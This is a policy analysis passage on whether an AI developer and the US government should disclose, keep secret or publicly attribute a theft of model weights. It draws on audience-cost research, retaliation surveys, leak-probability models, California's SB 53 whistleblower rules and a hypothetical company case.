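"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) gives four reasons to doubt the theory that public threats show resolve because voters punish leaders who back down. Leaders rarely make threats they cannot escape, and prefer vague warnings that leave the time and method open. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech. They also care about national honour whether or not their leader has threatened anyone. Authoritarian governments do not interpret democratic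 politics in the way the theory requires.

The Suez crisis of 1956 should have been an easy case for audience cost theory. Britain and France gave Egypt a clear ultimatum, attacked, and then stopped under American pressure. Snyder and Borghard classify it as a crisis in which the audience did not punish the leader for backing down. But Prime Minister Anthony Eden resigned two months after the ceasefire, officially because of ill health, so that classification is open to question.

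Another of their examples is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a dispute between Britain and France over the upper Nile. The British public was already furious, and hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, when he published his government's uncompromising letters to France. Publishing them seemed to make it harder for him to back down, but his hard public position is better explained as a result of the anger at home than as its cause.

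Believers in audience costs can reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to break, so the most powerful audience costs would rarely show up in history. Snyder and Borghard partly agree, but answer that leaders do sometimes break threats, and that the consequences are then visible. Their evidence is strongest against the claim that audience costs usually decide crises. It doesn't show that a president who made a specific, televised threat over a stolen model could drop it without political damage.

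A government can back down from a public threat most easily when new information justifies it. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. In survey experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz (2009), which Snyder and Borghard describe, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new facts that made backing down prudent. Early findings about a model theft are often wrong, so a government might well have such facts to point to, but it would then be blamed instead for having accused the wrong party.

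### Whether the public would want retaliation

Voters can also demand retaliation when no leader has threatened it. Several experiments have measured how strongly they do so after cyberattacks, but none appears to have involved a stolen AI model.

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the country should respond to an attack on a US power plant. Respondents were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack that did the same harm. Slides by Schneider (2018) set out a design of this kind, with nine scenarios that combine three means of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with different consequences, including economic damage and loss of life.

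A poll about a real intrusion found something similar. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42% of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, by hacking or physical means, after Russian hackers tampered with SolarWinds' software. Another 42% preferred sanctions, 9% a public denunciation of Russia, and 6% no response. But more than two thirds wanted offensive retaliation when asked about a hypothetical "physical, in-person attack" in which Russia stole large amounts of personal data.

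This comparison is the closest to a theft of weights, because both cases involved stolen information. It suggests that the public might react more strongly if a foreign agent had walked out of a developer's office with the weights than if hackers had copied them from abroad. But the word "attack" may explain part of the difference, and respondents were comparing a vague real event with a dramatic invented one.

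In another experiment, 800 people recruited online responded to a simulated international crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred a more aggressive response, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). Players who took China's side in a related war game also tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby through diplomats.

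In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support retaliation in kind and want a harsher response as damage and casualties grow. A theft of weights causes no visible damage at first, so the initial demand for retaliation might be modest. If somebody later used the stolen model in an attack that killed people, the public would already know from the earlier accusation whom to blame.

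Jardine, Porter and Shandler's *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) gave 2,025 Americans a series of choices about how to respond to cyberattacks. Support for retaliation fell when it was less certain who was responsible. Uncertainty reduced support more when the suspect was an ally, because respondents were less likely to give rivals the benefit of the doubt. A statement that a rival state was "probably" responsible might therefore calm the public less than intended.

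Hedgecock and Sukin argue in *Responding to uncertainty* that how covert an attack is matters more to escalation than its type or the damage it does. They identify the certainty and timing of attribution as two parts of covertness that affect support for retaliation. If they are right, a government has some control over public pressure to retaliate, because it decides when to name a culprit and how confident to sound.

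All these respondents answered in private, without politicians or television hosts urging them to be angry. They also knew little about what a frontier model can do. People who think of one as a weapon might react to its theft more as they would to a stolen warhead than to a stolen database. The surveys give reason to doubt that publicity would automatically produce an irresistible demand for revenge, but a president facing an election might not rely on them.

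### Announcing, naming and threatening

A public statement about a theft can contain three different acts, and they commit a government to different degrees.

A public statement that "an unauthorised party has copied the weights of an American AI model" may embarrass the developer, but it gives voters nobody else to be angry with and contains no promise that a leader could later break.

A statement that hackers working for a named state's intelligence service copied the weights is a public attribution. It contains no threat, so strictly speaking it creates no audience costs. But reporters will ask what the government plans to do. Snyder and Borghard argue that national honour matters to voters even without a threat, so an accusation with no response could still hurt a leader. Egloff and Smeets also warn in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021) that attribution can harden hostility between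 two states and limit a government's options.

If a government threatens, "We will impose sanctions on March 1 unless the people responsible are under arrest," anyone can check on March 2 whether it kept its word. A warning of "serious consequences" is deliberately weaker, because almost any later action could satisfy it.

Governments often combine the three acts in one press conference, but they don't have to. A president worried about being trapped into escalating could announce a theft without naming a suspect, which would still let hospitals and software makers prepare. The announcement alone would do little to show resolve, because the thief would learn only that the theft had been detected.

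A developer can't threaten sanctions, but if it is the first to accuse a foreign state of the theft, the White House has to endorse the claim, dispute it or look evasive within a day, perhaps before intelligence agencies have checked it. This is a good reason to leave it to the government to name a state, even if the developer announces the theft itself.

### What a government can gain by naming the culprit

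Egloff and Smeets argue that attribution succeeds only if it serves a specific goal, and that more of it is not always better. They list possible goals: setting rules for acceptable behaviour, deterring or stopping attackers, wasting an attacker's time, helping defenders, building a coalition and strengthening the reputation of the agencies involved. An intelligence agency that solves a famous case may find it easier to defend its budget, so there is reason to be a little suspicious when it recommends publicity.

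Public disclosure has a poor record as a deterrent. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which concluded that disclosures had "unequivocally failed" if they were meant to prevent similar behaviour. The disclosures did temporarily interrupt the groups' operations, as Mandiant's report did with APT1.

Setting rules is also difficult, because most states spy and international law says little about spying in peacetime. Egloff and Smeets therefore advise against choosing espionage as the first example of unacceptable conduct. A government is more convincing when it condemns something that it and its allies don't do, such as stealing commercial secrets to help their own companies. The victim of a model theft would call it industrial espionage, but the thief's government could privately regard the model as a military capability and its theft as ordinary spying.

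Attribution may work better as a warning to defenders. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said that network administrators have more flaws than they have time to fix, but move quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using one. If a thief broke into a developer's systems through a flaw in widely used software, naming the state responsible could lead other organizations to fix that flaw sooner.

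Publicity can also give diplomats leverage. In May 2014, the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The two countries were preparing for a presidential summit, and Egloff and Smeets say the indictment moved cybersecurity up the agenda. But a badly timed accusation can spoil negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment and a Chinese institution jointly studied how the two countries approach public accusations about cyber operations, because the accusations themselves can cause tension.

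Before naming a state, a government also has to know what the state did. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a scale of ten degrees of state responsibility. At one end, a government helps to stop the hackers. At the other, it carries out the operation with its own forces and outside hackers together. The degrees in between include deliberately ignoring hackers and encouraging them. Investigators might learn from logs which computer copied the weights without learning who gave the order. An accusation that ignores these distinctions could create pressure to punish a government for something a private company did.

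The United States formally accused a foreign government after one famous intrusion but not after another. In November 2014, hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and began publishing its private emails, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on December 19. President Barack Obama promised a proportional response at a time and place of America's choosing, and announced sanctions two weeks later. In June 2015, the government revealed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held security-clearance records on about 21.5 million people. The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect and said American spies would have taken the same opportunity, but the administration made no formal accusation. The Sony attack was destructive and tried to silence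 a film company, whereas the OPM breach looked like traditional espionage against a government. A theft of model weights would resemble the OPM breach in method, but its victim would be a private company, as in the Sony attack. The two cases suggest that a government can disclose an intrusion without publicly confronting the suspected state, and that a vaguely worded threat leaves room for a limited response.

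In *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, Kaminska (2021) treats American tolerance of cyberattacks as a general pattern. The uncertainty in her title fits the survey results on attribution. Both leaders and voters seem less ready to retaliate when they are unsure what happened.

A government can stay silent at first and attribute an operation publicly later, as the Netherlands did in 2018. On April 13, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Netherlands expelled them but said nothing publicly until October 4. By then it had coordinated with Britain and other countries, and could show journalists the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to Moscow airport. Egloff and Smeets note that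 this revealed almost nothing about secret sources, because the Dutch had caught the men in person. It would have been much harder to hold such a press conference if the evidence had come from a hacked Russian computer.

### Whether admitting a theft looks weak

The thief already knows about the theft, and other capable intelligence services can test a developer's defences for themselves. This weakens one reason a government might have for secrecy, the fear that admitting a theft would make the country look like an easy target.

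The stronger concern is that publicity may draw other adversaries' attention to what a government finds most alarming. Egloff and Smeets describe an argument that Iran expanded its online influence operations partly because Russia's operations in the United States had received so much publicity. A president who called stolen weights a national catastrophe could persuade a state with no AI espionage programme to start one. A plain statement would carry less of this risk.

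Some culprits would welcome a public accusation. Egloff and Smeets give the hypothetical example of the terrorist group ISIS briefly taking British government websites offline. Accusing ISIS publicly would not shame it, and might make a minor nuisance look like a serious capability. A state that likes to appear able to break rules might benefit in the same way, while one that presents itself as law-abiding would suffer more. After the US agencies' September 2026 warning named Chinese companies, China defended distillation as a standard technique, which suggests that an accused government may also dispute the rule it is accused of breaking.

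A government's actions after it announces a theft probably matter more than the admission. If it names a foreign state but does nothing else, other states learn that theft brings little more than bad publicity. Staying silent and taking no action would teach the thief that theft has no consequences at all. Egloff and Smeets warn that others may read long toleration of a practice as acceptance of it. A quiet arrest, a private protest or stronger security could show the thief that the theft had consequences, without committing the government to anything in public.

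Exposure may also provoke the thief. Egloff and Smeets cite Otto and Spaniel's finding that exposing a more determined attacker is more likely to lead to escalation. A government that had already decided to build its military plans around the stolen model might move faster once exposed, since it would no longer have a secret to protect.

### Why rivals hide each other's acts

States sometimes conceal their rivals' hostile acts to avoid public pressure to escalate. *Secret Wars* (Austin Carson, 2018) argues that secrecy can keep a limited conflict from growing.

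His most striking example comes from the Korean War. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Soviet pilots were fighting United Nations aircraft over North Korea. According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of the book (Winter-Levy, 2019), the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Both the Soviet Union and the United States hid this, and the United States kept the secret for about half a century.

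Carson argues that both governments feared a wider war. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, hawks could have demanded an attack on the Soviet Union. Publicity could also have led each government to misjudge how far the other wanted to go. The Soviet Union's decision to fight secretly showed that it cared about the outcome but wanted to limit the conflict, and the United States showed that it wanted the same by not exposing the pilots. The two governments didn't have to discuss this arrangement.

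Carson told E-International Relations that adversaries should often resist the temptation to expose each other for public relations wins. A government that discovered that a foreign state held stolen model weights might follow this advice if it feared that an accusation would ruin arms talks or strengthen officials who wanted a military response.

The comparison with Korea has limits. Soviet pilots had to keep flying, so the United States could watch Soviet behavior and respond each day. A thief with a complete copy of a model may give the victim nothing further to observe. Silence also signals restraint only if the thief knows that the victim has noticed. A thief that believes the theft went undetected will see the silence as an opportunity.

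Such a secret is also harder to keep now. The American government controlled most of the evidence about Soviet pilots, but a company's staff, outside investigators and possibly shareholders would know about a model theft. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators have made covert acts more visible, and that Carson says little about cyberspace. Carson expects states to rely more on "open secrets", which people know about but governments do not acknowledge. Bloch and McManus give the example of Russia, which in 2014 denied helping separatists in eastern Ukraine despite overwhelming evidence. An unconvincing denial may still help both governments, since it spares the accused state a public admission and gives its rival an excuse not to act.

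Winter-Levy also asks how people should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public to avoid a wider war. Carson's argument doesn't require total deception after a model theft, because the pressure he worries about comes mainly from publicly naming a hostile state. A government could announce the theft, warn those at risk and keep the suspect's identity secret.

### Whether private signals are credible

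Several researchers have argued that a private threat can be credible, even if public threats work because voters can punish a leader who breaks them.

Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) uses a model in which both governments have an audience at home. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be just as effective because it lets the other leader give in without humiliation. Suppose a foreign government would lose 4 units by shutting down a project based on a stolen model, and 10 units from American sanctions. If the threat of sanctions is public and certain, humiliation might add 7 units to the loss from giving in, for a total of 11, so the government refuses. If the threat is private and the government sees only a 60% chance that it is serious, its expected loss from refusing is 6. That is more than the 4 it would lose by giving in quietly, so it gives in.

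The example holds only if conceding in public would be very humiliating. A leader who could present a concession as a generous gesture would lose little by making it publicly, and the president would then do better to make the threat public, because a public threat is more credible.

Private promises can be believable too. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo studies secret reassurance between enemies, which has sometimes led to cooperation and even peace. She argues that a leader can convince an enemy that a private reassurance is sincere, even when the leader gives up nothing to make it. Her work concerns promises of peaceful intentions, so it offers less support for private threats. After a theft, it would apply to a message such as "we know you have the model, and we will not retaliate if you keep it away from your military".

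A government can also show resolve through actions that only its rival will see. *Covert Communication*, by Carson and Yarhi-Milo, discusses how President Richard Nixon used the bombing of Cambodia to convey his intentions to his adversaries while hiding it from the public. The equivalent after a theft might be a covert operation against the laboratory that holds the weights. This would demand more of the government than words and so might be easier to believe, but it would also be an escalation.

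A cyber operation meant as a signal could also easily be misunderstood. Schneider's slides report no evidence from war games that cyber operations are effective signals, partly because the target struggles to connect an action with its effect. Engineers whose chips failed, for example, might blame the manufacturer. A diplomat could send a clearer signal by describing one true detail of the theft in a private meeting, but that detail might expose a source.

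Egloff and Smeets note that an attacker may read public attribution as an escalation if it follows private accusations. This can be useful, since the government can still go public if the private message fails, but only while the theft is secret. If a journalist reveals the theft first, the foreign government may conclude that the victim broke an understanding to keep the matter private.

### Escalation in secret: the theft in *AI 2027*

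A government may retaliate for a theft even if the public hasn't been told about it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, a theft leads to retaliation without any public announcement.

In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most capable model of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in February 2027. A monitoring system detects an unusual data transfer that clearly points to a state, and the company's leaders inform the White House. The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the Chinese company trying to use the model. The attacks do little serious damage because China has isolated much of its computing power from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are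 serious.

In this sequence, officials retaliate because they believe the stolen model could help China win an AI race. A confidential report is enough to start the escalation because it reaches the people who can order cyberattacks. Audience costs play no part, since the president makes no public threat that voters could hold against him, and there is no public demand for revenge.

A scenario is not evidence that a real president would behave this way, and its plot depends on assumptions about how much one model would speed up AI research. But in this one, the pressure to escalate comes from inside the government, where secrecy cannot remove it. Carson's argument is about governments that want to avoid a wider conflict and need protection from hawks outside. If the hawks are inside the government, hiding the theft may give them more freedom. In the SolarWinds poll, fewer than half of Americans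 wanted offensive retaliation, so a president who had to defend the sabotage of DeepCent publicly might have faced more resistance than the one in the story.

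## How long could a theft be kept secret?

A developer could probably keep a theft secret for months. Keeping it secret for years would require that very few people know and that the thief also stay quiet. Silence therefore often only delays disclosure, and somebody else may choose when it happens. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the theft. The chance that the news gets out within a year is then 18% if 200 people know and 86% if 2,000 people know.

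### How a hidden theft comes out

Current and former staff are the most obvious sources of a leak. Two people familiar with OpenAI's 2023 breach told the New York Times about it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner spoke openly about his security memo after OpenAI fired him. Former employees have less to lose because the company can't fire them, although many still own its shares. Someone could also reveal a theft by accident, for instance by sending a message to the wrong group.

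Journalists usually need a source or a document, but a reporter who already suspects something can also piece together clues. If a developer suddenly replaced every employee's password, banned staff from trading its shares and postponed a training run, a reporter would have good reason to ask why.

Other organisations may find the theft without help from the developer's staff. A security firm investigating a breach at another company could trace the intruder to a server and find the developer's files there. A customer whose data the thief also took can publish its own account, as Notion did after the Fireworks breach. Prosecutors can reveal a theft when they charge a suspect, as they did with Linwei Ding.

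The thief might publish the model, advertise it or demand money for keeping quiet. People may also recognize the copy when they use it. When someone posted Mistral's model under another name, users soon noticed the resemblance. Users would find it harder to identify a copy behind a paid service, because a model distilled from the original can also resemble it. Outsiders could then only suspect a theft, and the developer could decline to confirm it.

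### A simple model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated how quickly a secret shared by many people should leak. He wanted to show that large scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed hidden. He assumes that leaks happen independently and at random, and that a single leak is enough to expose the secret. A slightly simplified version of his formula is:

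chance of exposure by time t = 1 − exp(−Npt)

The expected number of leaks per year is the number of people who know about the theft multiplied by the yearly leak rate per person. With 200 people and a rate of 0.1%, that is 0.2 leaks per year. The chance of no leak in the first year is then exp(−0.2), or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of exposure.

The table gives the chance of exposure within one year and within five years. Its lowest rate, 0.0245%, is the highest that Grimes derived from real scandals. The other two rates are assumptions. A rate of 0.1% might fit a fairly loyal staff, and 1% might fit a staff alarmed or angry about the silence.

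| People who know | Leak rate 0.0245% | Leak rate 0.1% | Leak rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% in one year, 2% in five | 2% in one year, 10% in five | 18% in one year, 63% in five |
| 200 | 5% in one year, 22% in five | 18% in one year, 63% in five | 86% in one year, over 99% in five |
| 2,000 | 39% in one year, 91% in five | 86% in one year, over 99% in five | Over 99% in one year |

In this model, sharing the secret with ten times as many people raises the risk of exposure as much as making each person ten times more likely to leak it. A year without a leak doesn't lower the risk for the next year. If 200 people know and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure is 18% in the first year and, if the secret holds, 18% again in the second.

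The number of people who know usually grows during an investigation. The formula still works if Nt is replaced by the sum of the years each person has known. If 20 people know for the first three months and 200 know for the next nine, the total is 155 person-years. At a rate of 0.1% per person-year, the chance of exposure during that year is about 14%.

The formula covers only leaks by people who share the secret. The thief, other victims and prosecutors could also expose the theft. Adding a yearly rate of outside exposure, q, to account for them gives 1 − exp(−(Np + q)t). If q is 0.2, the chance of exposure in the first year rises from 2% to 20% for a group of 20 people with a leak rate of 0.1%. Cutting the group to 10 would lower it only to about 19%. A developer that has already limited the secret to a few people gains little by limiting it further.

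### How reliable are the leak rates?

Grimes estimated p from only three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%. His estimates range from 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year, a sixtyfold difference.

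The headcounts are rough. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. If only 1,000 had known, the estimated leak rate would be thirty times higher. He chose large numbers to make his conspiracies look as durable as possible. A developer that used his lowest rate would therefore overestimate how long its own secret would last.

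The choice of cases may push the estimates the other way. Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed conspiracies could make p too high, because it omits secrets that never came out. He thinks his cautious headcounts more than make up for this, but nobody can check that without knowing about the omitted secrets. Some large secrets do last a long time. The United States hid its knowledge of Soviet pilots in the Korean War for about half a century.

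Grimes's original equation also contained an error. In his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes fixed the equation about five weeks later in *Correction* (2016). The mistake did not affect his main results, which assume that the number of people who know the secret stays constant.

Grimes's formula also differs from the simplified one when many people know, though the two almost agree for small groups. His formula replaces Np with the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which can't exceed one. It therefore never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. With 2,000 people and a rate of 0.1%, it gives 58%, compared with 86% in the table.

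Both versions treat leaks as independent, but layoffs or a dispute over safety could make many people want to talk at once. Employees also differ in how likely they are to leak, and one security engineer with a troubled conscience may pose a greater risk than a hundred colleagues who heard a brief announcement.

### OpenAI's fifteen months

OpenAI's executives told its several hundred employees about the breach roughly fifteen months before the public learned of it. If 500 people knew, a leak rate of 0.11% per person per year would have given a 50% chance of exposure in that time. Grimes's highest rate would have given only a 14% chance.

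The 0.1% rate in the table is therefore plausible for an AI company, but one case can't establish it, especially one known only because it leaked. If OpenAI had told only 20 people, the same 0.11% rate would have given about a 3% chance of exposure in fifteen months. The executives' decision to tell the whole staff may have mattered more than how discreet the staff were.

News of a weight theft today could leak faster, because employees who thought the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon would have a stronger reason to speak than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. It could also leak more slowly, because executives would probably tell fewer people. Even so, the security team, directors, lawyers, outside investigators and FBI agents could easily total more than 20 people.

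### What a whistleblower may say

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it harder to hide a theft from the government. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for certain reports or using contracts to prevent those reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that this could include anyone who works on information security, because the law's whistleblower chapter counts a theft of weights that causes property loss as a critical safety incident. A court might interpret "covered employees" more narrowly.

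An employee needs more than knowledge of a theft to qualify for whistleblower protection, because a developer that stays silent about a theft that has hurt nobody usually breaks no SB 53 reporting rule. One other ground is that the developer violated its own published safety framework or made misleading statements about its risks. Employees outside the covered group can also report those violations under California's general whistleblower law.

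A covered employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The risk can arise from how a developer stores a model, so poor protection of weights could qualify. But the law sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, and LawAI points out that cyberattacks directed by a human do not count. The law might therefore protect an employee who feared that the thief would use the model to make a biological weapon, but might not protect one who feared that foreign spies would direct it to attack a power grid.

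The law also limits whom the employee can tell. The text on FindLaw lists the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or covered colleagues with the power to act. It does not mention journalists, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. It is unclear whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

A covered employee's report is as confidential as a developer's own incident report, so if a developer hides a theft from the authorities, a whistleblower can report it to them without the public finding out.

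Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. This is a serious gap because AI companies hire contractors for safety testing, and outside investigators would probably know about a theft. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that legislators had limited the protections to certain staff and certain threats.

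The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, but an employee can also sue. If the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can complain anonymously, and share the complaints with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This would make it harder for executives to hide a theft from their board. But LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who had complained, especially if few employees can use the channel.

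Securities law gives staff a financial reason to report a theft that a company has hidden from investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. It also forbids agreements that stop people from contacting it.

### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

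In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

The terms for Apollo come from its own statements, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

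| Evaluator | What it plans to publish | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, on training and on evaluations and internal use | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

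OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The principles for outside assessments that it published in September include time to fix problems before the findings appear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a weakness that other attackers could use, but less sense for the news that someone has stolen the weights.

These evaluators study how models behave and whether safeguards work, so they may never come across a theft. METR's staff at Anthropic seem the most likely to hear of one because they have wider access. Anthropic would have a good case for redacting a weakness it had not yet fixed, but a weaker case for redacting the theft itself months after removing the intruder.

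If an OpenAI employee mentioned a theft to an evaluator from Apollo Research, Apollo could not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce may also say whether restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Readers might still learn only that OpenAI had withheld something, not what it was.

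Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise concerns with it directly. So if executives had hidden a theft from the board, an evaluator who discovered it could tell directors without making the theft public. But SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation.

### What makes secrecy easier

A government can classify what it knows about a theft, especially if it learned of the theft from a spy or an intercepted message. Officials and company staff given that information could go to prison for leaking it. This should make leaks less likely, but it would not rule them out. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the classified PRISM surveillance program about six years after it began.

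Even if the government classified information about a theft, the developer's staff could still know about it from unclassified evidence. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would not normally include a developer's own network logs. The order also forbids officials to classify information merely to avoid embarrassment.

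Confidentiality agreements bind more people but carry lighter penalties. A developer can require investigators, consultants and departing employees to keep quiet, and sue those who don't. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports to the authorities, but not contracts that forbid them to talk to reporters. Owning shares may also discourage employees from leaking, since those with most of their savings in the company would lose money if the news lowered the share price.

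A theft is easiest to keep secret when the thief also wants it kept secret. A foreign intelligence service that keeps the copy in its own laboratory won't advertise it, and may avoid any use that could reveal where the model came from. But engineers in that laboratory also know about the theft, and one of them could defect or talk. If 20 people know at the developer and 200 at the laboratory, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of exposure in the first year is about 20%, compared with 2% from the developer's staff alone.

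The thief's interests can also change. A state that had stayed quiet for two years might reveal the theft during a dispute to embarrass a rival government, and the developer would have no say in the timing.

### Being found out

A developer that announces a theft itself can first remove the intruder and warn other companies, and it can leave out the weakness the thief used. If somebody else breaks the story, the developer may have a few hours to answer a reporter who already has its internal documents. The published story might include technical details that the developer would have withheld, or mistakes that it can't correct without revealing more.

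When a company has hidden a theft, people also ask who knew, when they knew and why they said nothing, and they reread the company's earlier claims about its security. They then find its later assurances harder to believe. A developer might truthfully say that the thief took only one model, but other companies would have reason to doubt it when they needed to decide how to respond. Investors and courts may also punish the concealment separately from the theft.

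How well a developer could defend its secrecy depends largely on whom it told privately. If it had called the FBI and warned other developers within days, it could produce dated records and argue that it had delayed only the public disclosure. OpenAI did not call the FBI about its 2023 breach, so when the breach became public, the company could cite only its own judgement of who the hacker was.

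## How could a developer and a government choose in a concrete case?

A developer that loses an unreleased model should usually call the FBI at once, privately warn the people who can act, and announce the theft after removing the intruder. In a hypothetical but realistic case, this does far less harm than total silence or accusing a foreign state in the first week. It is only slightly better than announcing the theft immediately, and the advantage comes mainly from the risk that the intruder may still be in the developer's systems.

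Larkfield is an imaginary American AI company listed on Nasdaq. In early 2027 it is withholding a two-terabyte model from release because the model is unusually good at hacking. Larkfield has signed the EU's code of practice. A thief steals the model but takes no customer or defence data.

### Day 1: a suspicious transfer

On a Monday morning, a monitoring program flags an engineer's account. Over fifteen days the account has sent 1.6 terabytes, or 80% of the model, out of the network at about ten megabits per second, the most Larkfield allows. Larkfield doesn't know whether the rest left by another route, whether the engineer is the thief or a victim, or whether an intruder is still inside.

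Larkfield has few legal duties so far. The state AI laws require no report because the theft has hurt nobody. Securities law requires Larkfield to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. The EU code's five-day reporting period may also have started, although Larkfield could argue that the code does not cover an unreleased model. To be safe, Larkfield sends the European AI Office a short notice on Friday.

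Larkfield could take any of the disclosure steps, but a public statement could only describe a suspicious transfer. Larkfield calls the FBI the same day and tells about twenty people inside the company, who must stop trading its shares. It copies its logs to a place the account can't reach. It also lowers the transfer limit for everyone, which looks like routine maintenance.

### Day 4: a probable theft

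By Thursday, investigators have found that the other 0.4 terabytes left through a backup service, so the copy is probably complete. The intruder used the engineer's password and a flaw in a widely used remote-access program. Investigators know of two ways the intruder could get back into the network and suspect a third.

Larkfield's directors decide that the theft is material because investors expect the model to earn much of next year's revenue. The company now has until the following Wednesday, day 10, to announce the theft, and it asks the Justice Department for a delay. Its lawyers also check the federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure. In mid-2026, that rule still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

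Larkfield and the government can now choose among four courses:

- **Silence:** Larkfield withdraws its request, tells no one else and hopes the theft never comes out. This would break securities law.
- **Confidential report with limited warnings:** Larkfield works with the FBI, warns chosen companies, and announces the theft some weeks later.
- **Early public disclosure:** Larkfield gives the same private warnings and announces the theft immediately, without naming a suspect.
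- **Public attribution:** the government also names the foreign state it suspects.

### What each choice would cost

No past case can supply the costs, so all the numbers here are illustrative. One unit stands for $100 million, and the assumptions are these:

- With no warning, misuse of the model costs other people 20 units if a state keeps it, 50 if criminals sell it and 80 if a leaker publishes it. Private warnings prevent 40% of this. Adding early publicity raises the figure to 50%, because it reaches organisations that nobody thought to call.
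- Announcing the theft costs Larkfield 10 units through lawsuits and a lower share price. If somebody else exposes a hidden theft, the cost is 50. The chance of exposure is 20% with a state, 60% with criminals and 100% with a leaker.
- There is a 50% chance that the intruder is still inside on day 4. An intruder who reads an announcement would do another 20 units of damage, for example by taking a second model, so early publicity has an expected cost of 10 units.
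- Naming a state costs the government 8 units in damaged relations and exposed sources if the accusation is right, and 25 if it is wrong.

Suppose criminals took the model. Silence then leads to a loss of 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80 units. A confidential report with limited warnings leads to a loss of 0.6 × 50 + 10 = 40. Early publicity leads to a loss of 0.5 × 50 + 10 + 10 = 45, or 70 if it includes a wrong accusation against a state. The last column of the table weights the losses for the three possible thieves by how likely investigators think each one is.

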